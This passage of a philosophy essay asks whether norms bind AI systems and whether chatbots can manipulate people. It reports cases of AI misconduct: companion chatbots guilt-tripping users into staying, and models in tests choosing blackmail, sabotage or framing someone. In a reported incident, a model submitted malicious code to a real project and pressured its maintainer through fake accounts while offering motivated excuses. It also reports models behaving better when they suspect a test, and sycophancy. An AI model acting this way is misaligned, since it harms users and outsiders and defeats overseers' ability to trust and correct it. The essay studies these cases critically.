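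Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, similarly concludes that the technology need only be reliable, while the people involved with it must be trustworthy. Song also objects that Simion and Kelp's account would allow machines to betray us. Kelp and Simion aren't sure that this is absurd. They borrow Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague, John, who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but you can't feel betrayed if he doesn't, because he has no duty to. Kelp and Simion think that betrayal requires an expectation based on a norm, and that functional norms support such expectations. But an expectation about a thing need not be directed at that thing. If a new kettle doesn't boil, the buyer has a legitimate complaint against the shop rather than the kettle.

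Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Normativity* (2008) gives some reason to doubt that people and kettles differ so sharply. Thomson separated evaluative judgments, such as that something is a good umbrella, from directive ones. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, her examples of directive judgments include both that a toaster should toast evenly and that George ought to be kind to his little brother. She explained directive judgments in terms of defects. What a toaster is determines what it must do to avoid being defective, whereas nothing would count as a defective pebble. Roughly, a thing ought to do something if it belongs to a kind whose members are defective when they don't do it. A toaster that burns one side of the bread is a defective toaster, and if George is cruel to his brother, he is to that extent a defective human being.

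If Thomson is right, the same sort of "ought" applies to George and the toaster, and it would be arbitrary to say that norms bind only one of them. But we resent George's cruelty and don't resent the toaster. Something other than the "ought" must then explain the resentment, and norm-violation accounts need to include it. On the natural reading of Baron's account, for example, a manipulator shows other people less concern than she owes them, which is more than having a defect.

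### A chatbot that does its job well

Even if functions do bind machines, the farewell example raises a separate difficulty, because the companion chatbot's function is to prolong use. De Freitas and colleagues point out that many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. When the chatbot answers "goodnight" by saying that it will be lonely, it does what its function requires. If it had just wished the woman a good night's sleep, it would have fallen short of that function. So if functional norms are the only norms that bind the chatbot, the honest goodbye breaks a norm and the manipulative one doesn't, which is the opposite of what a norm-violation account of manipulation needs.

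Carter uses YouTube's recommender system to raise a similar problem about trustworthiness. Its function is to keep people watching, and it has played a part in recommending conspiracy videos. If every function generates obligations that count towards trustworthiness, a recommender that is perfect at keeping people watching is perfectly trustworthy, which Carter considers unacceptable. Simion and Kelp could instead count only functions that involve representing things accurately, such as recognising tumours or faces. But then DeepMind's AlphaCode, whose function is to write useful programs, would not count as trustworthy, for no good reason.

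Kelp and Simion accept that all functions count. They say that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories or doing what is morally right, because it has no such function and so no such obligation. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who swiftly kills when his boss orders it. They add that the moral norms about recommenders govern how *we* use and modify them. This is a reasonable defence of their account of trustworthiness, but it means that the obligations they find in machines do not help a defender of claim 1, since on their view a duty not to manipulate people would be one of the moral norms that apply to us.

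Thomson's theory offers a way to criticise the gang member that isn't available for the chatbot. A gang member who refuses to kill may be a defective gang member, but he is also a human being, and killing on command would make him a defective human being. Vossen (2011) explains in *On Thomson's Normativity* that, for Thomson, when such "oughts" conflict, the one from the more general kind eliminates the other, so the gang member ought not to kill. Vossen finds elimination too crude and prefers to say that some "oughts" have more weight than others. On either view, the companion chatbot has no obvious counterpart to being human. It is also a computer program and an artefact, but manipulating people doesn't make something a defective program or artefact.

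The standards for companions may not apply to the chatbot, even though the company sells it as a friend. If it belonged to the kind *companion*, it would be a bad one for making you feel guilty about going to bed. But it may be a companion only in the sense that a decoy duck is a duck, and a decoy isn't defective for being unable to fly.

Rune Nyrup, another critic to whom Kelp and Simion reply, suggests a way round this problem. AI systems often take over roles that people used to have, so he derives a system's obligations from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice. Saying goodnight is a social practice, and whoever hears it should let the other person go. Kelp and Simion object that factory machines also took over human roles, and nobody thinks that moral norms bind a welding robot. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a companion's role consists of dealing with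 another person and a welder's mostly doesn't. But even if Nyrup has found the right standard for goodnights, we still need a reason to think that it binds the chatbot, and not just the company that builds it.

### Could the chatbot have a better function?

A defender of the functional route may answer that we have misidentified the chatbot's function. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AI companions can relieve loneliness. Perhaps such apps persist because they comfort people, in which case comforting people is their etiological function and overrides their design function of prolonging use. But it is unclear whose benefit should count. Knives persist because they benefit their users, whereas a companion app may persist because it benefits the company that sells it. Comforting someone is also compatible with manipulating her, because a lonely person may be comforted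 to hear that someone will miss her.

Pleading may also be bad for business. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics that kept people chatting also made them more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. Needy and coercive language had the worst effects. If the chatbot's function is to keep customers for years rather than for another minute, the line about loneliness may be a malfunction. But on this view, the line is wrong only because it puts customers off, so a subtler reply that kept the woman up just as late without annoying her would be fine.

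Other chatbots have functions that fit the norm against manipulation better. People use general-purpose assistants to get information and help, so an assistant that misleads them performs its function badly. The wellness app Flourish, which produced no manipulative farewells in the audit, may be another example. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and was the only one of the six apps that offered no premium add-ons.

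This reply leaves out many of the systems that people accuse of manipulation. The function of recommendation algorithms, targeted advertising and most companion apps is to get people to watch, buy or stay. The reply works best for satnavs and cancer detectors, which hardly anyone suspects of manipulating people.

The fit is imperfect even for assistants. An assistant that shames a man into taking his blood pressure tablets may help him more than one that explains what they do. One can also inform people while manipulating them, as Klenk's politician does if Klenk is right about her.

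An assistant's function may also differ from what its makers say it is. Carter wrote in 2023 that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT for conversational fluency, at the expense of accuracy where the two conflict. De Freitas and colleagues describe a related problem, sycophancy, in which chatbots trained on people's preferences flatter them or echo their beliefs. Suppose that developers intend an assistant to inform people, but training favours flattering answers because users rate them highly, and these answers keep the assistant popular. Its design function is to inform, while its etiological function is arguably to please. Under Simion and Kelp's rule, the etiological norm takes precedence. This rule protected patients from a bad designer in the cancer detector case, but here it would put market success ahead of a good designer's intentions.

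### Falling short without being bound

Someone who concedes that functional norms measure machines without binding them could still try to defend the idea that machines manipulate people by giving up claim 2. Falling short of a standard would then count as breaking it, even if the standard doesn't bind the thing that falls short. The standard couldn't be the companion chatbot's functional norm, because the pleading reply meets that. It would have to be a standard for influence in general, perhaps that whatever influences people should leave them able to decide for themselves. We often apply standards unrelated to a thing's own function, as when a gardener calls a thriving plant a weed.

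The difficulty is to distinguish a manipulative machine from a faulty one. Suppose Tonya stays at the party an hour longer than she meant to because the clock on the wall is slow. The clock has given her a false belief and so interfered with her decision, as Irving would have done if he had set it back an hour. The clock falls short of the standard for influence, but it doesn't manipulate her.

Or suppose a bug makes a bank's customer service chatbot tell one departing customer that it will be lonely without him, and he politely stays for another minute. The words, their effect and the shortfall are the same as in the farewell example, but most people would call this a glitch. The companion chatbot's reply seems different because training favoured replies that kept people talking. This difference doesn't depend on whether either chatbot broke a norm.

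The standard might still be useful for separating manipulation from harmless influence. Training for engagement could also produce a chatbot that keeps people talking by being funny, and it would be odd to call every joke manipulative. Perhaps the jokes, unlike the pleading, leave people free to go to bed. But calling the chatbot manipulative on this basis would be like calling a mushroom poisonous. It would give people a good reason to avoid the chatbot without accusing it of doing wrong.

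## Can a machine recognise a norm and act on it?

Perhaps a clock's functional norm does not bind it because a clock cannot understand the norm or act on it. This suggests that a norm binds something only if that thing is norm-responsive, meaning that it can recognise what the norm requires and do it for that reason. If no machine meets this capacity condition, then claim 3, that norms do not bind machines, is true.

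The usual support for the condition is the principle that "ought" implies "can". For example, it makes no sense to tell a man with a broken leg that he ought to run for help. But the principle alone shows only that a norm can't bind something unable to do what it requires. A cot is able to keep quiet at night, and the companion chatbot could easily reply "sleep well", so both can do what the relevant norms require.

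We need a more demanding sense of "can" to reach the capacity condition. Suppose a robber orders a clerk to open a safe, and the clerk doesn't know the combination. He could turn the dial to the right numbers, but only by luck, so in this sense he can't open the safe. Likewise, something that can't recognise a norm conforms to it only by luck or because somebody else has arranged it. Requiring anything of it is pointless, because a requirement is supposed to work by being understood.

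The capacity condition requires a general ability to recognise a norm and act on it. A babysitter who drinks herself unconscious still neglects her duty, even though she can't respond to anything at the time. This general ability is not quite the same as the ability to comply. A man who has gambled away his rent can't pay it but still owes it, which some philosophers take to refute "ought implies can". He still knows what rent is, so the example doesn't refute the capacity condition, even if it refutes that principle.

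### Fitting a norm and following it

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, provided that enough people in a community follow it and demand that others follow it. Queueing for coffee is a norm by this definition, but putting milk in it is just common, because nobody demands it. An agent *represents* a norm if it knows that people follow it and demand it, and *complies* only if it tries to follow the instruction because of this. A robot that stops at the end of the queue because there is free floor space there conforms to the norm without complying with it.

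We can often tell the difference by changing the circumstances. Of the two drivers who pass the speed limit sign, the one stuck behind a tractor speeds up when the tractor turns off, while the other speeds up when the council raises the limit to forty.

Suppose the company behind the companion chatbot instructs it to let people go when they say goodnight. In a system like Chai's, the language model would use this instruction to draft several replies, and most of them might be polite goodbyes. The reward model would then choose the draft most likely to get an answer, without applying the instruction. If one draft in four pleads with the woman to stay, she may well receive that one.

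Following a norm takes more than responding to instructions. A thermostat responds when someone turns the dial, but it can't work out what a requirement means in a case nobody has spelled out. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they mentioned belonged to only one scene. Anyone who follows norms therefore has to recognise what kind of situation they are in. In 2019 the researchers thought that artificial agents were a long way from understanding scenes well enough. Today's language models easily recognise "I should probably get some sleep" as a goodbye, and can explain why pleading would be a poor answer. The harder question is whether such a model ever acts as it does *because* a norm requires it.

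### The argument from reward

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that a system trained by reward can never recognise a norm and act on it, however well it imitates people who do. A courtroom recording may produce the same true sentence as a witness, but only the witness can honour or breach an obligation to tell the truth. Sarma's main target is language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank sample answers, and engineers train a reward model to predict those rankings by giving each answer a single score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

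For Sarma, being governed by norms requires "incommensurability" and "apophatic responsiveness". Incommensurability means treating some boundaries as so fixed that no amount of anything else makes up for crossing them. Apophatic responsiveness is the ability to stop when such a boundary is threatened, even if continuing promises a better result. Sarma argues that stopping can't result from a calculation, because a system whose reasoning has gone wrong can't rely on that reasoning to detect the error. A second monitor would need a third to check it, and so on. The signal to stop has to work more like the pain that makes us pull a hand off a hot stove.

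Training on a single score supposedly prevents a system from treating a norm as something it can't trade away, and from stopping when a norm forbids an act. If accuracy is worth 100 points, a system that maximises its score will give up accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. It also can't stop in the required sense, because it treats a forbidden act as just an act with a very low score and moves on to the best-scoring alternative.

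Sarma thinks training a model to refuse bad requests doesn't change this, because the refusal is just another heavily weighted preference. This is meant to explain why carefully worded prompts, known as "jailbreaks", can get a model to do what it normally refuses to do. On this view, a filter that blocks bad outputs only manages the system from outside, and Constitutional AI, in which a model grades answers against written principles, turns the principles into a score. If Sarma is right, a companion chatbot might let the woman go to bed on most nights, but only because keeping her up didn't score well enough.

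The argument depends on the premise that maximising the score determines everything the system does, down to each internal step. Sarma calls this "constitutive optimization". This fairly describes training, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters in whatever direction raises the expected reward. But the reward model is normally not used after training. When someone types a message, the language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software picks one, and the process repeats, without any reward being calculated. Even if the software always picks the most probable token, that token may not be the one that would earn the highest reward.

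Past rewards explain why a network's parameters have their values, much as past exams may explain why a doctor knows the dose of a drug. But the doctor isn't necessarily trying to get good marks when treating a patient. A network might learn to pursue reward, but researchers would have to show that it had. It might instead learn something closer to "don't blackmail people", and apply this without calculating the reward.

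Sarma draws much the same distinction in defence of human beings. If optimisation rules out norm-responsiveness, then natural selection, which optimised our ancestors for reproduction, might seem to rule it out for us. Sarma replies that selection produced creatures that carry out adaptations, not creatures that maximise fitness. These creatures work by their own logic, so people can restrain themselves for the sake of a norm. This is a good reply, but a trained network is also a product of optimisation and might also work by its own logic. Sarma says that any disposition produced by training is by definition a weighted component of the reward function. By the same reasoning, a mother's love for her adopted child would be a component of reproductive fitness.

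Perhaps human brains contain mechanisms for overriding rewards and networks don't. But we would have to look inside networks to find out, whereas Sarma presents the argument as holding regardless of scale or date.

The premise does fit some machines. In a system like Chai's, the reward model is still used during the conversation. The drafting model isn't maximising anything, but the system as a whole chooses replies by maximising a score. So Sarma's argument applies best to engagement-driven systems, which are among those people most often accuse of manipulation.

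The other difficulty is that people routinely trade norms against each other. Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on how to rank phrases for requirements by strength, from "it is suggested" to "it is required", and they recommend that artificial agents settle conflicts by breaking the less important norm. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch so that she can help a neighbour get to hospital has broken one norm to follow another, but both still bind her.

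People also break norms to get things they merely want. Irving may know that he shouldn't guilt-trip Tonya and do it anyway because he wants company. If norms bound only those who refused to do this, they would fail to bind the people who break them most. Sarma says that people like Irving have the capacity to stop but don't use it, whereas the machine has no such capacity. Sarma also holds that outside observation can never prove that the capacity is present, but can prove that it is absent, through failures such as flattering users and inventing facts. But Irving also flatters people and makes things up, so these failures don't distinguish him from a machine. To do that, we would have to rely on the premise about maximising.

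### Feeling and acting for reasons

Some philosophers have given reasons to doubt that machines can recognise and act on norms, however they are trained. Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral Zombies*, compares algorithms to imaginary creatures that behave as we do but feel nothing. She argues that one needs experience of pain to understand what it means to inflict it, and that something without feelings can't value anything and so can't act for moral reasons. At most, its "values" would be entries on a list, with numbers for their importance.

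To treat the woman who says goodnight properly, the chatbot would have to recognise that she wants to go to bed, that she may feel guilty about leaving, and that it should not use her guilt to keep her from going. Perhaps only someone who has felt guilty can fully appreciate the last point, but a person can know that something is unacceptable without having had the relevant feeling. Someone who has never grieved, for example, can know not to tell jokes at a funeral. Véliz could reply that this person has felt other kinds of loss, while a machine has no feelings to draw on.

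Even so, a second-hand grasp of a norm is often enough to be bound by it. Most drivers couldn't say why a speed limit is thirty rather than thirty-five, but it still binds them. Véliz's argument works only if following a moral norm, unlike following a speed limit, requires caring about what the norm protects. If it does, an unfeeling machine could follow traffic rules and company policies but not the moral norm against manipulation, which is the one that matters for claim 1.

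Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) wrote about autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They argue that machines can't reproduce moral judgment, since no list of rules captures it. This is less of an obstacle for language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and don't work through a list. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that even a machine that always made the right decision wouldn't make it for the right reasons. They compare it to a racist who joins a just war to kill people he hates, but obeys all the rules of combat. There is something badly wrong with how he acts, although he does what a good soldier would do.

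The racist soldier isn't exempt from the rules of war, however. He would break them if he shot a prisoner, even though he has only ever obeyed them for bad reasons. A machine might be exempt if it couldn't act for any reason at all. Purves and colleagues argue that to act for a reason, one must have mental states such as beliefs and desires, or at least take something to count in favour of the action, and that machines do neither. Their argument therefore depends on whether machines have minds, which has long been disputed. The idea that they do was easier to dismiss in 2015 than it is now, when models write out considerations for and against an action before taking it.

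### Moral powers without sentience

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a being can be a person without sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share even if they disagreed about souls and minds. For Rawls, a person is anyone with two "moral powers". One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which involves understanding fair terms of cooperation, applying them and acting from them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, an idea of what makes one's life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience. If they are right, a machine that felt nothing could in principle be a person and have claims on the rest of us.

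Rawls's sense of justice includes norm-responsiveness, since acting *from* a principle takes more than behaving in line with it. So if an unfeeling machine could have a sense of justice, Véliz is mistaken that acting for moral reasons requires sentience. Sentience isn't enough for norm-responsiveness. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar remark that no one really disputes that pigs are sentient, but a pig that eats the lettuces in a neighbour's garden is not a thief.

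The two philosophers write that current AI systems, at their best, reason well, cooperate reliably and reflect capably on moral questions. But they deny that any current system has the moral powers, and doubt that any will unless someone deliberately builds it to have them. One requirement is persistence. Rawls ascribed the powers to people who exercise them over a complete life, whereas a running copy of a language model may last only a few minutes.

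A machine can fall well short of Rawls's standard and still follow some norms. A six-year-old has no settled view of what makes life worthwhile, but if her father tells her not to hit her brother, she can obey him or not. To follow a norm about goodnights, the chatbot only has to keep track of one conversation, not a lifetime. So even if Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that current systems are not persons, norms might still bind them.

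### Norms written for a machine

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. It sets out how Claude should act and, in most cases, why. Anthropic asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and to appeal to emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The companion chatbot's reply does not meet this standard unless the chatbot really is lonely and its loneliness bears on when the woman should go to bed. For a few matters with very high stakes, Anthropic sets fixed limits that Claude is not supposed to weigh against anything else. These limits are similar to the boundaries Sarma describes, but they don't cover everyday manipulation.

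The constitution has much in common with von Wright's prescriptions, since Anthropic issues it and addresses it to Claude. But addressing a norm to something doesn't enable it to respond. Someone can stick a note on a vending machine that reads "Please stop stealing people's coins", but the machine can't follow it. Whether Anthropic's norms are any different depends on how they affect Claude's behaviour.

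In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave older Claude models a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. After the team trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down very similar opportunities, the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

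The team then trained the model on conversations less like the test, in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice in keeping with the constitution. One topic was a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. This worked as well as the best of the earlier training and used about a twenty-eighth of the text. The most important step was to have Claude rewrite each piece of advice with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases. In one sample answer, a model trained on the advice turned down blackmail as "manipulative and unethical".

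In a further experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and the constitution doesn't directly mention the situations in the tests, but the model's blackmail rate still fell from 65% to 19%.

If the training had only given the model a list of things to avoid, the examples most like the test should have helped most. Examples of advice about copyright shouldn't make blackmail less likely unless the model learns something the cases have in common and applies it to new ones. A thermostat can't do that, and the result is good evidence that some models can recognise what a norm requires in situations nobody described to them.

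This is weaker evidence that the models act on the norm because it is a norm. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on the kinds of AI character it met in its original training text, some of it science fiction. The stories may then work by giving it a nicer character. They also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. A driver who takes a norm seriously thinks it still applies when she goes by another name. But people also acquire much of their character from stories and examples, and we don't conclude that their honesty is only a performance.

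The improvement from training directly on cases like the test also did not carry over to separate audits. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a wider problem at Anthropic, where alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By itself this doesn't show that norms fail to bind Claude outside those contexts. A boy who is polite only at his grandmother's house is still bound to be polite at school, because he could be polite there. It is less clear that Claude could follow a norm outside the contexts where training changed its behaviour.

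### The maintainer

An incident in July 2026 provides a harder test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had access to the real internet, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, its actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

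We would readily call this manipulation if a person had done it, because it combined trickery with pressure. It is also a better candidate for norm-breaking than the farewell example, since the model had not been trained to pester maintainers and came up with the scheme while working on its task. The conditions were unusual, though. UK AISI points out that the public doesn't get models in this form. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had also misconfigured its tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution, and had not previously realised that models with alignment training needed instructions against social engineering.

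Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to sixteen clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue its task in some runs, and in others asked it whether an attack would do harm.

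With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all sixteen clarifications. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said the attack would cause real harm. For some of them, the gap between what they said and what they did largely disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

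Mythos 5 may recognise what it ought to do and do something else, like a smoker who tells her children not to smoke. In that case the norm binds the model, and the model breaks it. Alternatively, the model may be able to state the norm without having learned to act on it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. On this second reading, the norm may never have affected what the model does in such tasks, however well it answers questions. Either reading would explain the gap between what the model says and what it does, so the gap doesn't show which is correct.

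### What would tell the two apart?

A further variation on the experiment is more informative. The researchers added a section to the summary that told Mythos 5 in capital letters not to attack. It then attacked in 3 of 25 runs, compared with all 25 without the instruction. They reasonably found it worrying that the model still attacked at all, but the drop shows that, unlike a sleepwalker, it could respond to a requirement in the middle of a long task.

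This is weaker support for claim 1 than its defenders would like. Mythos 5 changed its behaviour when given an explicit order, but not when it learned that a stranger would get hurt. A person who had internalised the moral norm against tricking and pressuring strangers would have needed only that information to change course. Perhaps Mythos 5 can follow instructions but not that norm. If so, it has the wrong kind of capacity for an account like Baron's, on which manipulators show less concern for the other person than they owe.

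The model's excuses suggest the opposite. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was part of the simulation. In 90% of its answers it cited a file in the project meant for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 17% it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer couldn't be one. This argument takes the norm against harming outsiders as a premise and concludes that there is no outsider to harm. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported carrying on, and they call this "motivated reasoning". Someone who thinks norms bind Mythos 5 can say that only something with some sensitivity to a norm needs an excuse for breaking it.

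But the questions may have prompted the excuses. People who write about hacking exercises often discuss whether a target is fair game, and a model trained on such writing might reproduce that discussion without it affecting the attack. The models also didn't always make excuses while they worked. Among the models that attacked, the share of attacking runs containing any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57%.

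A model's reasons for not attacking also matter. The institute ran eight models through a hundred simulated scenarios in which they could attack someone unconnected to the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's Opus 5 in 1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in none. When they held back, GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles in its written reasoning, while Opus 5 mostly wrote that attacking would be harmful or outside the task. Both nearly always conformed to the norm, but only Opus 5 seems to have done so because of the norm, like the driver who slowed down because of the sign rather than the one stuck behind the tractor.

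A third kind of driver slows down because she has spotted a speed camera. She doesn't follow the limit for its own sake, but she knows what it is and can keep to it, so it binds her. Newer Claude models may be like this driver. They attacked less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. Behaving well only under observation would be a serious defect in a model, but it would support the view that the model meets the capacity condition.

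Researchers could test whether a norm influences a model by offering it two equally easy ways of finishing a task, only one of which involves pressuring a stranger. A person would probably prefer not to guilt-trip someone if asking nicely worked just as well. A model that the norm didn't influence would have no reason to prefer the option without pressure, so if a model reliably chose that option, even with no sign of a test, the norm would seem to have some influence on it. The experiment would have to use unfamiliar kinds of pressure, so that the model couldn't simply repeat trained behaviour.

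The other kind of evidence comes from inside the model. Models' written reasoning is an uncertain guide to why they act, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey's team studies models' internal activity, partly to find out what they were "thinking" when they misbehaved. Suppose researchers found the internal pattern that leads Mythos 5 to answer that an attack would hurt someone. They could check whether the pattern is also active during the attack, and whether strengthening it makes the model stop. Mythos 5 resembles the smoker if the pattern is active but something else overrides it, and the student if the pattern is inactive during long tasks and nothing in them can switch it on.

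The claim that no machine can recognise a norm and act on it is too strong on present evidence. Some frontier models apply norms to cases that their training didn't cover, and an instruction can stop Mythos 5 from carrying out an attack that it otherwise would. The evidence is weaker for moral norms, and weaker still for a companion app that picks its replies by engagement score. So if being able to respond to a norm were enough to be bound by it, claim 3 would be false for some assistants but might still be true for the chatbot that says it will be lonely.

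Being able to respond to a norm may not be enough to be bound by it. A woman walking past a golf club in trainers can read the dress code on the gate, and she could go home and change her shoes. But she doesn't breach the code by keeping her trainers on, because she isn't a member.

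## Must something be answerable to others before a norm binds it?

A golf club's dress code doesn't bind a passer-by in trainers because nobody at the club can require anything of her. If she joined, the secretary could ask her to explain her shoes and suspend her for a month if she had no good excuse. Joining would change only her relationship to the other members, not her ability to read or understand the code, but that would be enough for the code to bind her.

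Some philosophers think that machines are always in the passer-by's position, because they are not answerable to anyone. Something is answerable if others can demand reasons from it and sanction it for a breach. According to the answerability condition, a norm binds only what is answerable. If this condition holds and machines are not answerable, then norms do not bind machines (claim 3), even if some models can recognise norms and act on them.

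The condition can't require that anyone is likely to impose a sanction, since the speed limit binds a driver even on an empty road. Nor can it require that anyone has the legal power to impose one. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the King of England may be immune from prosecution, yet we can still say whether his actions are lawful. But the driver and the king could both explain themselves if asked, and both have something to lose.

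Moral norms fit the golf club model badly, because people don't join morality and can't resign from it. Still, some philosophers tie moral norms to sanctions too. John Stuart Mill held that we call an action wrong only if we think the person ought to be punished for it by the law, other people's opinion or their own conscience. If Mill was right, it makes little sense to say that something did wrong when no law, opinion or conscience could punish it.

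### Can anyone sanction a chatbot?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, ask whether AI systems can assert things, which means putting them forward as true rather than, say, reciting them. Their argument that current language models cannot do so runs roughly as follows:

1. Assertion is a social practice governed by norms.
2. To take part in this practice, one must be open to sanction by the agents one deals with.
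3. So only something that those agents can sanction can assert anything.
4. The people who deal with a fine-tuned language model cannot sanction it.
5. So a fine-tuned language model cannot assert anything.

Butlin and Viebahn also require that an asserter's outputs have the function of describing how things are. A model trained only to continue text fails this requirement, but fine-tuning for correctness may be enough to meet it. A fine-tuned model could then malfunction by producing a false output, as a thermometer does when it reads too high, without asserting anything.

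Extending the argument from assertion to manipulation takes a further step. Someone who isn't playing chess can't make an illegal move, but she can still wrong the players by knocking over the board. Similarly, something that can't assert can't lie, but it may still be able to guilt-trip people, as Noggle's Hansel does by sulking. To support claim 3, the argument needs Mill's view or something like it, so that moral norms, like the rules of a practice, bind only those open to sanction.

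Telling a chatbot off can change its replies without punishing it, though many people who use chatbots will doubt premise 4 because they tell them off all the time. Suppose the companion chatbot tells the woman that her train leaves at nine, when it leaves at eight. She corrects it, and it apologises and uses the right time from then on. A friend would do the same, but he would also be a little embarrassed, and she would be slower to trust him about trains. The chatbot's next reply differs because her message is now part of the text it works from. A satnav also changes its directions when a driver misses a turning, and that doesn't mean the driver has punished it.

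She could also give the reply a bad rating. This looks more like a penalty, but it usually doesn't affect the model she is talking to. At most, engineers later use the rating to train a new version, which may give better replies.

Retraining changes a model, sometimes drastically, but the company does it, whereas Butlin and Viebahn require that the agents a thing deals with be able to sanction it. This may not matter much, since courts, rather than victims, sentence burglars. The greater difficulty is that retraining looks like a repair, and a watchmaker doesn't punish a clock by adjusting it. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, compare fine-tuning with teaching a dog to sit. A treat works because the dog already wants food, whereas developers who train a model on human feedback also set the model's goal, and the reward stops once the model is in use.

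All these doubts concern whether the chatbot has anything to lose, and a sanction does seem to require this. A referee who shows a yellow card to a spectator hasn't penalised him, because the card matters only to someone who is playing. What counts as having something to lose is less clear. Perhaps the loss has to hurt, or perhaps the sanction only has to set back a goal that its target has, as losing a queen sets back a chess program.

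If a setback is enough to count as a sanction, an AI agent with a task to finish is easier to sanction than a chatbot that only talks. When Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, it needed the maintainer to accept the code. If the maintainer had noticed the deception and blocked the fake accounts, the person the model was dealing with would have made its task harder because it had broken a norm. So premise 4 may be false of some AI agents, even if it is true of the companion chatbot.

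Butlin and Viebahn also discuss proxy assertions, which AI systems can produce on behalf of people. When a bank's chatbot gives the opening hours, perhaps the bank asserts them, as it would by putting a notice on the door. Proxy assertion works less well for the farewell example. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* describes a responsibility gap that arises because commitments in speech are tied to particular speakers. When the chatbot tells the woman that it will be lonely, the company isn't telling her that the company will be lonely.

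### Remorse and punishment

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a sanction has to be able to hurt. In their view, we can hold something responsible only if we can conceive of it feeling remorse and deserving punishment, and of ourselves feeling remorse for having blamed it unjustly. Punishment, unlike rehabilitation, is linked to suffering. We tell remorse from mere irritation at the consequences by people's faces and tone of voice. Machines lack bodies that would let us draw this distinction, and Sparrow and Flenady ask what it would mean to say that something like a filing cabinet felt remorse.

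Sparrow and Flenady also conclude that machines cannot assert anything, but their argument differs from Butlin and Viebahn's. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something commits one to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that this is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run, so the child can't really mean it. If asserting something makes one responsible for it, and machines can't be responsible for anything, then machines can't assert. Sparrow and Flenady infer that a machine's output justifies a belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for that output.

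We can't use this argument to establish claim 3, because it starts from the premise that machines can't be morally responsible. Sparrow and Flenady describe this as a near consensus. Their remarks about remorse and bodies support the premise, but they admit the details are controversial and say their wider argument doesn't depend on them.

The emphasis on faces and voices is hard to accept. Suppose a man is paralysed except for his eyes and types with an eye tracker. He can make a promise and break it, and his friends can judge whether he is sorry from what he writes and whether he does it again. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that his friends know he is human and so know what his remorse would be like. But this makes the body look like evidence of feelings, whereas they hold that the word "remorse" has no clear content without a body that could express it.

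### Standing that no ability confers

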